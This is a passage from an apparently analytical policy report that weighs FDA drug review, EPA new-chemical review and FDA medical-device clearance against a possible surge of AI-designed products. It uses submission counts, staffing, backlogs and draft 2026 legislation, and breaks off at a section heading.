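FDA still uses its power to refuse drugs. It approved 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard ones from fiscal 2024 on the first attempt. When it refuses, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the faults, and the company may fix them and try again. FDA turned down Regeneron's cancer drug Lynozyfic after eight months. The company took almost five months to respond, and FDA approved the drug about six months later. Over the past decade, FDA approved just under 56 novel drugs and biologics a year and sent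 157 such letters in total, according to American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development Impacts of Recent FDA Regulatory Efforts*. More than one decision in five was therefore a refusal, though some of those drugs later won approval.

### The AI-designed drugs closest to approval

No regulator appears to have approved an AI-designed drug by early December 2026. The best-documented candidate is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick TNIK, the protein the drug blocks, and another to generate and refine the molecule. Chancellor credits AI with cutting the drug's timeline from six years to two and a half.

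In a 12-week phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Patients on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The result is encouraging, but 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

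On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib, which it called the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and measure how fast their forced vital capacity declines over 52 weeks. These details and the trial's American and Chinese registry entries appear in 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial site's AI-written summary of the company's announcement. Full results can't arrive before late 2027, because the last patient to join must also take part for a year.

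Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along, having already succeeded in phase 3. AJMC (2026) reported that in July 2026 Takeda was still planning to submit it to FDA. According to Dermatology Times, the application was expected within Takeda's current fiscal year. It is less clear whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug. *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results*, a post on the blog of the recruitment company Talent500, calls it one, but Insilico's claim to have the first phase 3 trial makes sense only if zasocitinib doesn't count as a product of generative AI. Either way, the two drugs would add two applications to the roughly 150 that FDA receives each year.

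People sometimes make the number of AI-generated drugs look much larger by counting every submission that involves AI. Chancellor writes that the FDA has seen a rapid increase in submissions for drugs developed using AI, but a company can use AI to recruit patients or analyse results for a molecule that chemists designed without it. Such submissions may take longer to review, but they are not evidence that AI is producing more drugs.

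### Filings have barely moved

FDA's drug centre received 1,210 new commercial INDs in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts Calendar Year 2025*. The table compares this with the agency's counts for 2020 to 2024. The total also includes research INDs, which usually come from universities and hospitals. Marketing application counts use fiscal years, which start the previous October, and they include vaccines and gene therapies, which the IND counts leave out.

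| Year | New commercial INDs | All new INDs | Marketing applications | Of which biologics or new active ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,253 | 2,182 | 156 | 83 |
| 2021 | 1,259 | 2,068 | 175 | 81 |
| 2022 | 1,124 | 1,865 | 131 | 76 |
| 2023 | 1,062 | 1,724 | 155 | 65 |
| 2024 | 1,139 | 1,855 | 129 | 73 |
| 2025 | 1,210 | 1,960 | 157 | 75 |

Commercial INDs have risen by 14 percent since 2023, but there were still fewer in 2025 than in 2020 or 2021. Marketing applications fluctuate without an obvious trend. FDA's *CDER Original INDs Received* lists 713 commercial INDs in 2006, which implies growth of roughly 3 percent a year since then, and much of that growth came before companies used AI to design drugs. FDA received 2,481 new INDs in 1992, more than in any year in the table, though most of them were not commercial.

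These figures also give a rough idea of how many drugs fail. There are about 21 commercial INDs for every novel approval (about 1,200 a year compared with 56). This ratio isn't a true success rate, because this year's approvals come from INDs that companies filed many years ago and some INDs cover drugs already on sale. But it shows how much a surge in INDs could shrink before it reached the marketing stage.

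The counts don't identify drugs designed by AI, so an increase in AI-designed drugs could be hiding a fall in other drugs. The recent rise could equally come from a recovery in investment. Most drugs designed with the AI tools of 2025 and 2026 have not had time to get through animal tests, so a surge in INDs may still come, but the figures do rule out one having arrived by the end of 2025.

Earlier forecasts of a surge were too high. Pink Sheet's *How Much More Workload Can US FDA Handle?* reports that FDA's drug centre expected 10,389 active commercial INDs in fiscal 2023, up nearly 15 percent in two years. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity Calendar Year 2025* records 9,527 for calendar 2023 and only 9,932 for 2025. Vid Desai, FDA's former chief information officer, estimates that the agency's submissions doubled in the past 20 years and will probably double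 again in the next 20, according to *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026). That is about 3.5 percent a year. Even so, Desai thinks volume and complexity are growing faster than AI's ability to help the agency cope.

Companies did file more requests to make major changes to how they manufacture approved drugs, which require FDA's permission. They sent 1,667 in fiscal 2025, a third more than the average of the previous five years. FDA doesn't explain the increase, and nothing links it to AI. But these requests don't usually need a new trial in patients, so AI could increase their number.

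The time per application has grown slowly too. In the three years to September 2025, FDA staff spent an average of 7,849 hours on each application for a biologic or a new active ingredient, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. That was up 1.7 percent from the three-year average a year earlier. At that rate, the hours would double in about 40 years, compared with about seven years at 10 percent, the lowest rate in Naito's simulation of overloaded institutions. However, a three-year average smooths out sudden changes. It also measures the time reviewers spent rather than the time they needed, so if a staff shortage forced them to hurry, the figure would fall and FDA would look more efficient.

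### Plenty of money, too few reviewers

While filings hardly changed, FDA lost many of the people who handle them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a "mass exodus" in 2025 that included layoffs and early retirement offers. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions. Recruiting may be hard while the remaining staff feel insecure. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that in the autumn some of them worried that a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs.

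FDA's own staffing figures show a much smaller loss, at least for drug review. The Office of New Drugs, which leads the reviews, had the equivalent of 1,313 full-time staff working on the programme that industry fees support in fiscal 2025, about 2 percent fewer than the year before. But this measure is based on hours worked, so an hour from a new recruit counts the same as an hour from someone with 20 years' experience. Hiring also slowed sharply. FDA has promised the industry that it will fill 352 additional posts by 2027. It filled 100 posts towards its targets in fiscal 2024 and 24 in fiscal 2025, and some of those went to people who already worked there.

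The agency had the money to fill the posts it had promised. Fees pay for more than nine tenths of the Office of New Drugs' work on the programme, and the formula that sets them adjusts for workload. In fiscal 2025 the agency collected $98 million more in drug fees than it spent and carried forward $414 million, yet 58 of the posts due to be filled by then were empty. New recruits would also need time to learn the work. "You can't train a generation of reviewers overnight," Khushboo Sharma, a former deputy director of operations in the Office of New Drugs, told the conference that Borfitz covered.

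So far FDA has met most of its deadlines for decisions. It met all ten of its review targets for applications from fiscal 2024 and was meeting eight of ten for fiscal 2025, with a single late decision in each of the other two. BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025) reported that in August 2025 analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected 43 approvals that year, within the usual range of 37 to 68, and wrote that fears of a dysfunctional FDA "may be overblown". But it was too early to tell whether FDA would keep meeting its deadlines, because at the end of September 2025 it had decided only four of the 30 standard applications from fiscal 2025 for biologics and new active ingredients.

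The strain is easier to see in the advice FDA gives companies before they apply. The agency aims to schedule 90 percent of its most common type of meeting within 60 days. It managed 80 percent in fiscal 2024, before the departures, and 83 percent in fiscal 2025. Missing a meeting deadline probably seems less serious than missing a decision deadline, but companies that get less advice are likely to submit worse applications, which take longer to review.

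### Ten times as many candidates

If AI gave companies ten times as many molecules ready for a first human trial, the effect on FDA's workload would depend on which trials could expand. In 2025 FDA received 1,210 commercial INDs, which are applications to test a drug in people, and 75 applications to market biologics and new active ingredients. Chancellor estimates that the industry can run about 1,000 phase 3 trials a year, and expects research budgets to keep that capacity limited.

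If companies could start first trials for all the new candidates but run no more phase 3 trials than before, INDs would rise to 12,100 a year, or about 1,000 a month instead of 100. Marketing applications would rise much less, because no more drugs could enter phase 3. They might still rise somewhat, since companies could pick better drugs from a larger pool. If 60 percent of drugs in phase 3 now lead to an application, even perfect choices could raise applications only from 75 to 125.

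| | INDs a year | Novel marketing applications a year | Hours to review those applications | Equivalent full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,210 | 75 | 589,000 | 283 |
| All trial capacity stays fixed | About 1,210 | 75 to 125 | 589,000 to 981,000 | 283 to 472 |
| Only early trials grow tenfold | 12,100 | 75 to 125 | 589,000 to 981,000 | 283 to 472 |
| Early and late trials grow tenfold | 12,100 | 750 | 5.9 million | 2,830 |

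The last two columns use FDA's average of 7,849 hours per application and its standard work year of 2,080 hours. If late-stage capacity stayed fixed, FDA would need at most about 190 more people for these reviews. If all trials grew tenfold, it would need more than 2,500, almost twice the present full-time-equivalent staff of the Office of New Drugs.

FDA doesn't publish how long an IND takes to review. If each of the 10,890 extra INDs took 54 hours, together they would take as much time as FDA now spends on all its novel marketing applications. Split among a doctor, a toxicologist and a chemist, 54 hours is little more than two working days each, so the real burden could easily be larger.

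The extra work would also continue after the first 30 days. FDA has about eight active commercial INDs for every new one, which suggests that a file stays active for about eight years. Companies would drop most of the extra drugs after phase 1. If that lowered the average to three years, FDA would have 36,300 active files, almost four times as many as now, each bringing new trial plans and safety reports.

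The result for marketing applications depends almost entirely on phase 3 capacity. Chancellor's figure of 1,000 trials reflects how much companies will spend and how many hospitals and patients they can find, rather than a physical limit. Capacity would grow if AI made phase 3 trials cheaper, or made success likely enough to attract much more investment. Regulators could also raise capacity by accepting smaller trials, and then AI would add to their workload much sooner.

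The IND result depends on early trials, which are limited by the supply of volunteers and money. At 20 to 80 people each, 12,100 first trials would need between 242,000 and 968,000 volunteers a year. Companies that could not find volunteers or pay for the trials would have little reason to file, and the extra molecules would stay in the laboratory. Some companies would run their first trials in China or elsewhere, so FDA would not have to review an IND for those trials but would have less influence over the early research.

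### Which view the drug figures support

For marketing applications, the record favours the view that the approval system will cope. Drugs must go through physical trials first, so a rise in designs need not bring an equal rise in applications. Over the past few years, the government's decision to cut staff has threatened the regulator's capacity more than AI has. A 10 percent cut in reviewers raises the workload per reviewer by 11 percent, as much as an 11 percent increase in filings would.

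INDs give more support to the view that submissions will outgrow review. They need animal tests but no human trials, so they can multiply much earlier. They are also subject to tacit approval, and a shortage of reviewers is not a legal reason for a hold, so a trial could begin before anyone at the agency has read the file properly. An ethics board would still have to approve the trial, but Mikhail already counts ethics review among the bottlenecks. A mistake at this stage would at first endanger dozens of volunteers, rather than the millions who might take an approved drug.

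FDA could settle much of this dispute with information it already has or could easily collect. All 4,951 full-time-equivalent staff in its drug centre must record their time, so the agency could probably publish the hours they spend on each new IND and show whether those hours are falling as filings rise. It could ask applicants whether an AI system designed the molecule, and report how many of those drugs FDA puts on hold and how many reach phase 3. To find out whether rushed reviewers miss more dangers, FDA would also have to give a sample of old INDs to a second team with plenty of time and count the dangers the first team overlooked.

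## Chemicals: what happens when reviews miss their deadlines

EPA's record on new chemicals can show what years of overload do to an approval process, whereas FDA still meets most of its deadlines for drugs. EPA has missed most of its deadlines since 2017, the year after Congress replaced tacit approval with express approval. Comparing the periods before and after that change is close to an experiment on what happens when a regulator doesn't respond in time, although Congress tightened the safety standard at the same time.

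### Silence before and after 2016

Under the old rule, a company could start production after 90 days if EPA had not objected, even if the agency's staff had run out of time. EPA dropped about four fifths of premanufacture notices (PMNs) "from further review" under that rule. The wording implies that EPA took at least a first look at those chemicals, but it made no finding that they were safe.

EPA must now reach one of five determinations. If it finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start production. EPA must issue an order if the chemical may present such a risk, if there is too little information, or if production and exposure will be substantial. Most orders allow production under conditions, such as protective measures for workers, but some forbid it until the company has done tests. If EPA finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable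 risk, it must restrict or ban it.

By 1 August 2025 EPA had made 1,846 determinations under the new law and restricted or blocked the chemical in 57 percent of them. Under the old law, 20 in every 100 chemicals got a determination. Even if EPA had restricted all 20, about 37 more of every 100 probably reached the market without restrictions that it would impose today. Part of that difference comes from the new law's stricter standard rather than from closer review, and the figures don't measure whether the dropped chemicals harmed anyone.

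A formal determination also gives outsiders a decision they can challenge in court. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two non-governmental organisations sued in August 2026 over EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. Under the old rule, EPA might have dropped both notices without making such a decision.

### A long queue for fewer notices

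The table gives EPA's figures. "Notices" are mostly PMNs, plus a few for microorganisms and for new uses of existing chemicals. Completed notices include those that companies withdrew. Exemptions are a quicker route for chemicals that companies make in small amounts or barely release.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Notices completed | Of which cleared without restrictions | Exemption applications received | Exemption applications completed |
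|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 | 414 | 555 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 42 | 340 | 267 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 | 281 | 309 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 177 | 248 | 241 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 | 249 | 241 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 34 | 284 | 304 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 | 225 | 206 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 40 | 239 | 190 |
| 2025 (first ten months) | 138 | 126 | 25 | 189 | 214 |

EPA usually received at least 600 PMNs a year before 2016 but only 156 in fiscal 2025, according to Engler's *Written Testimony* (2026) to the Senate. Engler, a former EPA chemist, spoke for a coalition of chemical companies. Submissions fell by about three quarters, but Congress had greatly increased the work that an average notice requires. The overload therefore arose differently than in Naito's model, where submissions grow until reviewers can't keep up.

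EPA's estimate that its workload rose fivefold assumes that companies kept filing as before. When EPA received 600 notices a year, it made about 120 determinations. In fiscal 2024 it received 192 notices, which require 192 determinations, only 1.6 times as many. Either each determination now takes far longer, or EPA gets through them less efficiently.

EPA typically met the initial 90-day deadline in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

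EPA fell behind in 2018, caught up in 2019 and 2020, and fell behind again from 2021 to 2023, when it received 666 notices and completed 476. In the two catch-up years, it cleared 62 percent of completed notices without restrictions, compared with 19 percent from 2022 to 2024. An agency can evidently shorten a queue by approving more readily, even if the law still requires express approval. But these figures don't prove that EPA was lenient to save time, since in 2017 it completed even more notices and cleared only 16 percent without restrictions.

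### Why the counts differ

People who quote figures for the backlog often count different things. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond counted all pending submissions and put the backlog at 571 on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, gives 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May. The trade group seems to have left out exemption applications. That would explain the difference of 118, since EPA had 112 of them pending the previous August.

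Both totals include notices that EPA still has time to decide, so neither is strictly a backlog. The trade group counts 416 of the 453 as more than 90 days old, and 307 as more than a year old. The 307 may be out of date, because the group's *New Chemicals Analysis* (2026) gave the same figure in January.

Of the 427 notices pending on 1 August 2025, 133 were waiting for action by the companies rather than EPA. In 61 of these cases, EPA was waiting for more information. In the other 72, it had drafted an order that the company had not yet signed.

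Counts of completed reviews also vary, as the table shows. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a survey by Prero, Culleen and other lawyers from several firms, counts 165 completed cases in fiscal 2024 and 135 in fiscal 2025.

| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | All notices, including withdrawals, by fiscal year | 216 | 126 in ten months |
| EPA | The same, without withdrawals | 182 | 112 in ten months |
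| Prero and colleagues | "Cases", by fiscal year | 165 | 135 |
| Engler | PMN determinations, by calendar year | 144 | 89 |

Excluding withdrawals, EPA was on course to complete about 134 reviews in fiscal 2025, almost exactly the lawyers' figure. Notices for microorganisms and new uses could account for the remaining gap for 2024, but Prero and colleagues don't define what they count as a case. By every count, EPA completed fewer reviews in 2025 than in 2024.

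At roughly 150 completed notices a year, including withdrawals, EPA would need three years to clear 453 notices even if companies stopped filing. Prero and colleagues see a promising sign in the 18 PMNs that EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025, which took less than six months on average. This is weak evidence that reviews have sped up, because counting only notices received and decided in the same fiscal year excludes any review that took more than 12 months.

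Engler and EPA define "restricted" differently. For 2019, Engler reports restrictions on 81 percent of PMN determinations, while EPA lists most of that year's notices as cleared without restrictions. The notices EPA lists this way can include chemicals covered by a significant new use rule, which requires companies to notify the agency before using a chemical in ways the rule specifies. Engler counts such rules as restrictions.

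### Too few staff, poor management or too strict a standard

In a 2023 report, GAO blamed the missed deadlines partly on gaps in workforce planning. In 2025 it compared EPA's management of the programme with 13 recommended practices and found that the agency didn't follow most of them. The New Chemicals Division drafted a strategic plan with five goals in August 2024, but the plan didn't identify the resources needed to reach each one. EPA agreed with both of GAO's recommendations but, according to GAO, had put neither in place by February 2026.

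This makes it hard to separate poor management from a shortage of staff. If EPA hasn't worked out how many reviewers it needs, nobody can say how many more it needs to hire. GAO also interviewed 19 manufacturers, 16 of which complained of delays, but it warned that the sample was too small to represent the whole industry.

The Democratic congressman Frank Pallone argues that adequate resources must come first, and in *Opening Statement* (2026) he also says that the chemical industry shares the blame for delays. Engler accepts that poor submissions and late information cause some delays, but tells Congress that the problem is "not a matter of EPA resources", because the number of determinations hardly changed after a budget increase in fiscal 2023.

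Engler's own table doesn't support this very well. It shows 101 PMN determinations in 2023 and 144 in 2024, a rise of 43 percent. A year's delay makes sense if EPA had to recruit and train people first. The number then fell to 89 in 2025, which money alone can't explain unless the agency also lost capacity. Elsewhere in the testimony, Engler names limited resources as one cause of delay and asks Congress for more funding.

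EPA's figures support the complaint about late information. In the first half of fiscal 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments the agency completed were rework, which includes reassessing a chemical after the company sends new information. In December 2024 EPA tightened its filing rules to reduce such rework.

Engler mainly argues that EPA misreads the law. According to the testimony, EPA restricts nearly every chemical unless it poses a low hazard to both health and the environment, however unlikely people are to come into contact with it. In one case, EPA restricted a biodegradable laundry ingredient because it might harm aquatic life. Engler calculated that the company's known processing site would exceed EPA's threshold only if it handled seven times the entire annual production. EPA replied that somebody could still exceed it in future. An industry advocate has reason to pick striking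 cases, but this one shows how a standard can create work that extra reviewers wouldn't remove.

It also gives companies less reason to test their chemicals. Engler says they avoid the expense because test results don't shorten the review or prevent a restriction, unless they show that the hazard is low. If so, EPA's approval process lacks one of the main strengths of FDA's, which is that it makes companies learn more about their products.

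More staff would probably help, but EPA plans to cut the equivalent of 61 full-time posts from its work on chemicals in fiscal 2027. *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026), by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, reports that industry fees pay for only about a quarter of the new-chemicals programme. Fees pay for more than nine tenths of the Office of New Drugs' work on drug applications, so extra filings bring EPA a much smaller share of the money needed to review them than they bring that office.

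### A quicker route for small quantities

A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption instead of filing a PMN. EPA is supposed to decide within 30 days but often takes longer. It may grant the exemption only if it determines that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. The exemption covers only the company that applied.

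Exemption applications rose from 48 percent of submissions in fiscal 2017 to 58 percent in the first ten months of fiscal 2025. Their number fell from 414 in 2017 to 239 in 2024, but notices fell faster. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that companies simply replaced notices with exemptions.

This route also moves faster. In the first ten months of fiscal 2025, EPA completed 214 exemption applications, 25 more than it received, and granted 188 of them. A company's chances seem to depend heavily on when it applies. EPA denied 119 of the 304 applications it completed in fiscal 2022, but none of 309 in 2019.

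AI-driven research could particularly increase demand for exemptions. The American Chemistry Council lists chip-making chemicals, battery additives and specialty polymers among their typical uses, and companies often want small batches of many variants of these. Although each exemption covers only a modest amount, a thousand of them could together allow production of up to 10,000 tonnes a year.

Since December 2024, EPA has barred companies from getting low-volume exemptions for PFAS, a family of fluorine-based chemicals, many of which take a very long time to break down. Environmental and labour groups have sued because they believe EPA can still fast-track some PFAS and other persistent chemicals.

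### The draft laws of 2026

EPA's power to collect fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave Congress a reason to reopen the law. Republicans in both chambers released drafts that would renew the fees and change how EPA reviews new chemicals. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), the House draft would revise many parts of the law, while the Senate draft focuses on new chemicals.

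Republicans in both chambers openly sought faster approval. In *Republicans Want to Make It Easier for Companies to Use New Chemicals*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee argued that its changes would help American businesses compete with China.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would keep express approval. If EPA missed a deadline, the company would still have to wait, but EPA's head would have to explain the failure in writing and could not delegate the task. With more than 400 notices overdue, writing these explanations could itself become a burden.

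The bigger change is that EPA would have to conclude that harm is "more likely than not" before it could find that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Suppose EPA thinks that each of 100 new chemicals has a 40 percent chance of causing serious harm. It could not restrict any of them on that ground, although about 40 would turn out to be harmful.

Missing information alone would no longer justify an order, and orders would become optional. When judging whether a chemical is safe enough to clear, EPA would consider only the uses the company named. It could also exempt chemicals that a regulator in another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has approved for the same uses. EPA would have to presume that such a chemical is safe unless someone showed otherwise.

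The Senate draft would sort chemicals into a "tiered review process" and define "unreasonable risk", according to E&E News' *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill* (2026). It would also let third parties carry out assessments, according to ChemLinked's *U.S. Senate Committee Examines Discussion Draft* (2026). Outside assessors would increase review capacity, but EPA would have to make sure they were independent of the companies.

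The critics' main fear is that a higher standard of proof would stop EPA from acting against harmful chemicals. Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) raises this objection to the Senate draft. Pallone said that the House draft "decimates critical protections". Paul Tonko, another House Democrat, also objected to the process, recalling in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that the 2016 reform followed years of meetings between the parties. Even the Senate committee's members largely agreed that its draft needed more work, according to E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering*.

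Congress then postponed the changes. A temporary spending law extended EPA's fee authority only until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). In November, Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Bergeson & Campbell, 2026) says the outgoing Congress may renew the fees, but expects no substantial changes to the law before its term ends.

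Express approval has survived ten years of delays and complaints, in good part because of party politics, which an election could change. The House draft also shows that lawmakers could still require companies to wait for EPA's approval while making it much harder for EPA to refuse.

### Registration in Europe

The European Union avoids a queue by letting companies start before officials have examined their evidence. Under its chemicals law, REACH, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports at least a tonne a year, and must supply more safety data as the quantity rises. The European Chemicals Agency first checks that the file is complete, not that the data are sound, and the company may start after three weeks if the agency does not object.

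Officials later examine a sample of the files in detail. The law originally required them to check at least 5 percent and now requires at least 20 percent. If they picked a fifth of the files at random and never made a mistake, they would still miss four fifths of the faulty ones. They can catch more by choosing suspicious files, and companies that fear a check may take more care.

The European minimum happens to match the share of notices on which EPA used to make determinations, but REACH makes companies supply test data, whereas a PMN requires only existing information. If a chemical registered in Europe later causes concern, officials at least have some evidence to start from. But REACH doesn't require registration below a tonne, so a company could make several hundred kilograms each of a thousand AI-designed substances without registering any of them. In the United States, the company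 would need an exemption or a PMN for each one it made for sale.

Engler says some companies have given up on American approval and sell their new chemicals abroad, including in Europe. The OECD exemption in the House draft could bring those products back to the United States. It isn't clear whether EPA would accept registration under REACH as foreign approval. If it did, companies could avoid a full American review by using files that no official had examined in detail.

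### If AI multiplies the notices

EPA's figures so far show no sign of a surge in AI-designed chemicals. A surge could come faster than it would for drugs, because a PMN doesn't require years of trials. But a company still needs a way to make the chemical and someone to buy it.

Suppose companies filed 1,500 notices a year and EPA could properly review 150. Under US law before 2016, the other 1,350 chemicals could go into production after 90 days with little or no scrutiny. Under a system like Europe's, all 1,500 could start within weeks, and officials would examine 150 of them afterwards. Under current US law, the 1,350 would have to wait, and the queue would grow by more than 4,000 notices in three years.

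The present law would protect the public best while it lasted. But some of the waiting chemicals would be safer than those in use, and customers would have to keep buying the older ones. A queue of about 450 notices has already helped produce two draft laws that would make approval easier. If ten times as many companies were waiting, Congress would find it much harder to keep the law unchanged.

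## Medical devices: clearance by similarity and changes approved in advance

FDA keeps up with thousands of device submissions a year mainly by keeping reviews short, which it does by requiring little of most devices. This approach is harder to apply to devices that contain AI, because their makers can retrain the software in days without recruiting patients. These devices give a better idea than drugs do of how a regulator might handle products that change quickly, although they aren't necessarily products of AI-driven research, since people may have designed all of a device.

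### Three risk classes

Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, pose little risk, and companies can sell most of them without FDA review. Class II devices pose a moderate risk and include most devices that contain AI. Class III devices keep patients alive or could do them serious harm. They generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires robust clinical evidence from the company, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center guide *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025).

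Companies bring most Class II devices to market through the 510(k) route. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, and often needs no clinical trial. If a moderate-risk device has no predicate, the company can use the De Novo route. FDA then creates a new device type and sets requirements for it, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate.

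### How similarity can drift

Suppose a company builds a neural network that marks possible tumours on lung scans, and names as its predicate an older program that did this with hand-written rules. FDA first asks whether the two have the same intended use, which they do, and then compares their technology, which differs. The new program can still pass if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and tests show that it is as safe and effective as the old one. The company might run those tests on stored scans. If FDA finds that the two are not equivalent, the company has to try another route.

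Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that this comparison doesn't suit machine learning, because a learned statistical model has little in common with a catheter or a leg brace. That objection is stronger against the legal category than against the example above, because a tumour detector's accuracy can be measured however it works internally. The objection matters more when the tests leave out the situations in which the two technologies fail differently.

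Software reuse has caused such failures before. Kim recalls the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that killed patients after its maker reused software from an earlier model without fully checking that it suited the new one. The earlier model had mechanical safety locks that hid the software's faults, and the Therac-25 replaced those locks with software.

Small differences can also add up. If FDA accepted any tumour detector whose detection rate was at most 2 percentage points below its predicate's, five successive clearances could lower the rate from 90 percent to 80 percent. In practice, many new devices are better than their predicates, and FDA can prevent this kind of decline by setting a fixed minimum for the device type. But a chain can also begin with weak evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warns that many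 predicates never had rigorous clinical validation.

The law bars a device from serving as a predicate if FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it to be adulterated or misbranded. But companies start most recalls themselves, and a device that its maker has recalled and repaired can still serve as a predicate for new devices.

### More AI devices, but no more submissions

FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to a count by the software firm IntuitionLabs. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports the same 510(k) share from a study of devices authorised by the end of 2025. FDA warns that its list is incomplete.

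The list had 950 entries in August 2024 and has grown by roughly 320 a year since. FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024, by Kim's count, while its approvals of all devices hardly changed. Submissions haven't risen much either. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) records 3,857 510(k)s in fiscal 2023, 3,554 in 2024, 3,966 in 2025 and 2,781 in the first nine months of 2026. These counts exclude 510(k)s that go first to outside reviewers, whom FDA (2026) accredits for some types of device.

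The table shows how long each route took for applications submitted in fiscal 2024, the latest year for which FDA has decided nearly all submissions. The PMA row includes supplements for major changes, and its times exclude the few cases that went to an advisory panel.

| Route | Submissions received | Average days with FDA | Average days with the company | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
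| 510(k) | 3,554 | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| De Novo | 78 | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| PMA | 69 | 171 | 149 | 320 |

MedTech Dive (2026) reports longer waits, of about 156 days for a 510(k) and 599 for a PMA, from an analysis by the investment bank BTIG. BTIG looked at devices that FDA authorised in the first half of 2026, regardless of when their makers applied, and a few very slow cases raised the PMA average.

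The 510(k) route is also much easier to pass. FDA cleared 83 percent of the 510(k)s it accepted for review in fiscal 2024 and granted 40 percent of the De Novo requests. Companies therefore have a strong reason to present a device as similar to an old one, even if it is new in ways that matter.

The radiology office, whose field accounts for about three quarters of AI devices, has so far cleared 456 of the 510(k)s from fiscal 2025 and refused five. But those submissions averaged 1.8 rounds of review, so reviewers sent most of them back with questions at least once. The office's average review time rose from 72 days for fiscal 2023 to 78 for fiscal 2025, though it still met its 90-day target almost every time. The increase is a sign of some strain, but the delays are far smaller than the backlog at EPA.

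Industry wants faster decisions. MedTech Dive reports that a draft agreement on fees and targets for 2028 to 2032 would lower the goal for total time to a 510(k) decision from 128 days to 112.

### Software that FDA doesn't review

FDA can also limit its workload by leaving some products out of review. In 2016 Congress excluded software for administration, patient records and healthy living from the definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

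In effect, the law makes the doctor the reviewer. This can work well for a program that cites a dosing guideline, because the doctor can look it up, but it works badly for a model that combines a scan, a blood test and ten years of notes in a way that nobody can follow. FDA therefore warned in its 2022 guidance that opaque algorithms and tools for urgent decisions might not qualify for the exclusion. Critics, including the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, thought this would discourage useful low-risk software.

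In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance on both decision support and wellness products. The Congressional Research Service calls the changes "somewhat deregulatory". *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, a RealClearHealth article by two doctors who wanted FDA to go further, calls them useful but modest. Guidance can't change the statute, but FDA uses it to tell companies where it thinks the boundary lies and which low-risk devices it will leave alone. An agency can therefore narrow what it reviews without a vote in Congress.

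Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers avoid medical claims or call their products wellness tools to avoid FDA oversight, and that consumers may not realise nobody has reviewed these products. Two products could run nearly the same model, and FDA might review only the one whose maker promises a diagnosis.

Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed type of result, makes the boundary harder to draw. A chatbot can discuss almost any illness, so its intended use depends partly on what people ask it. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before and after sale.

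### Approving changes before the company makes them

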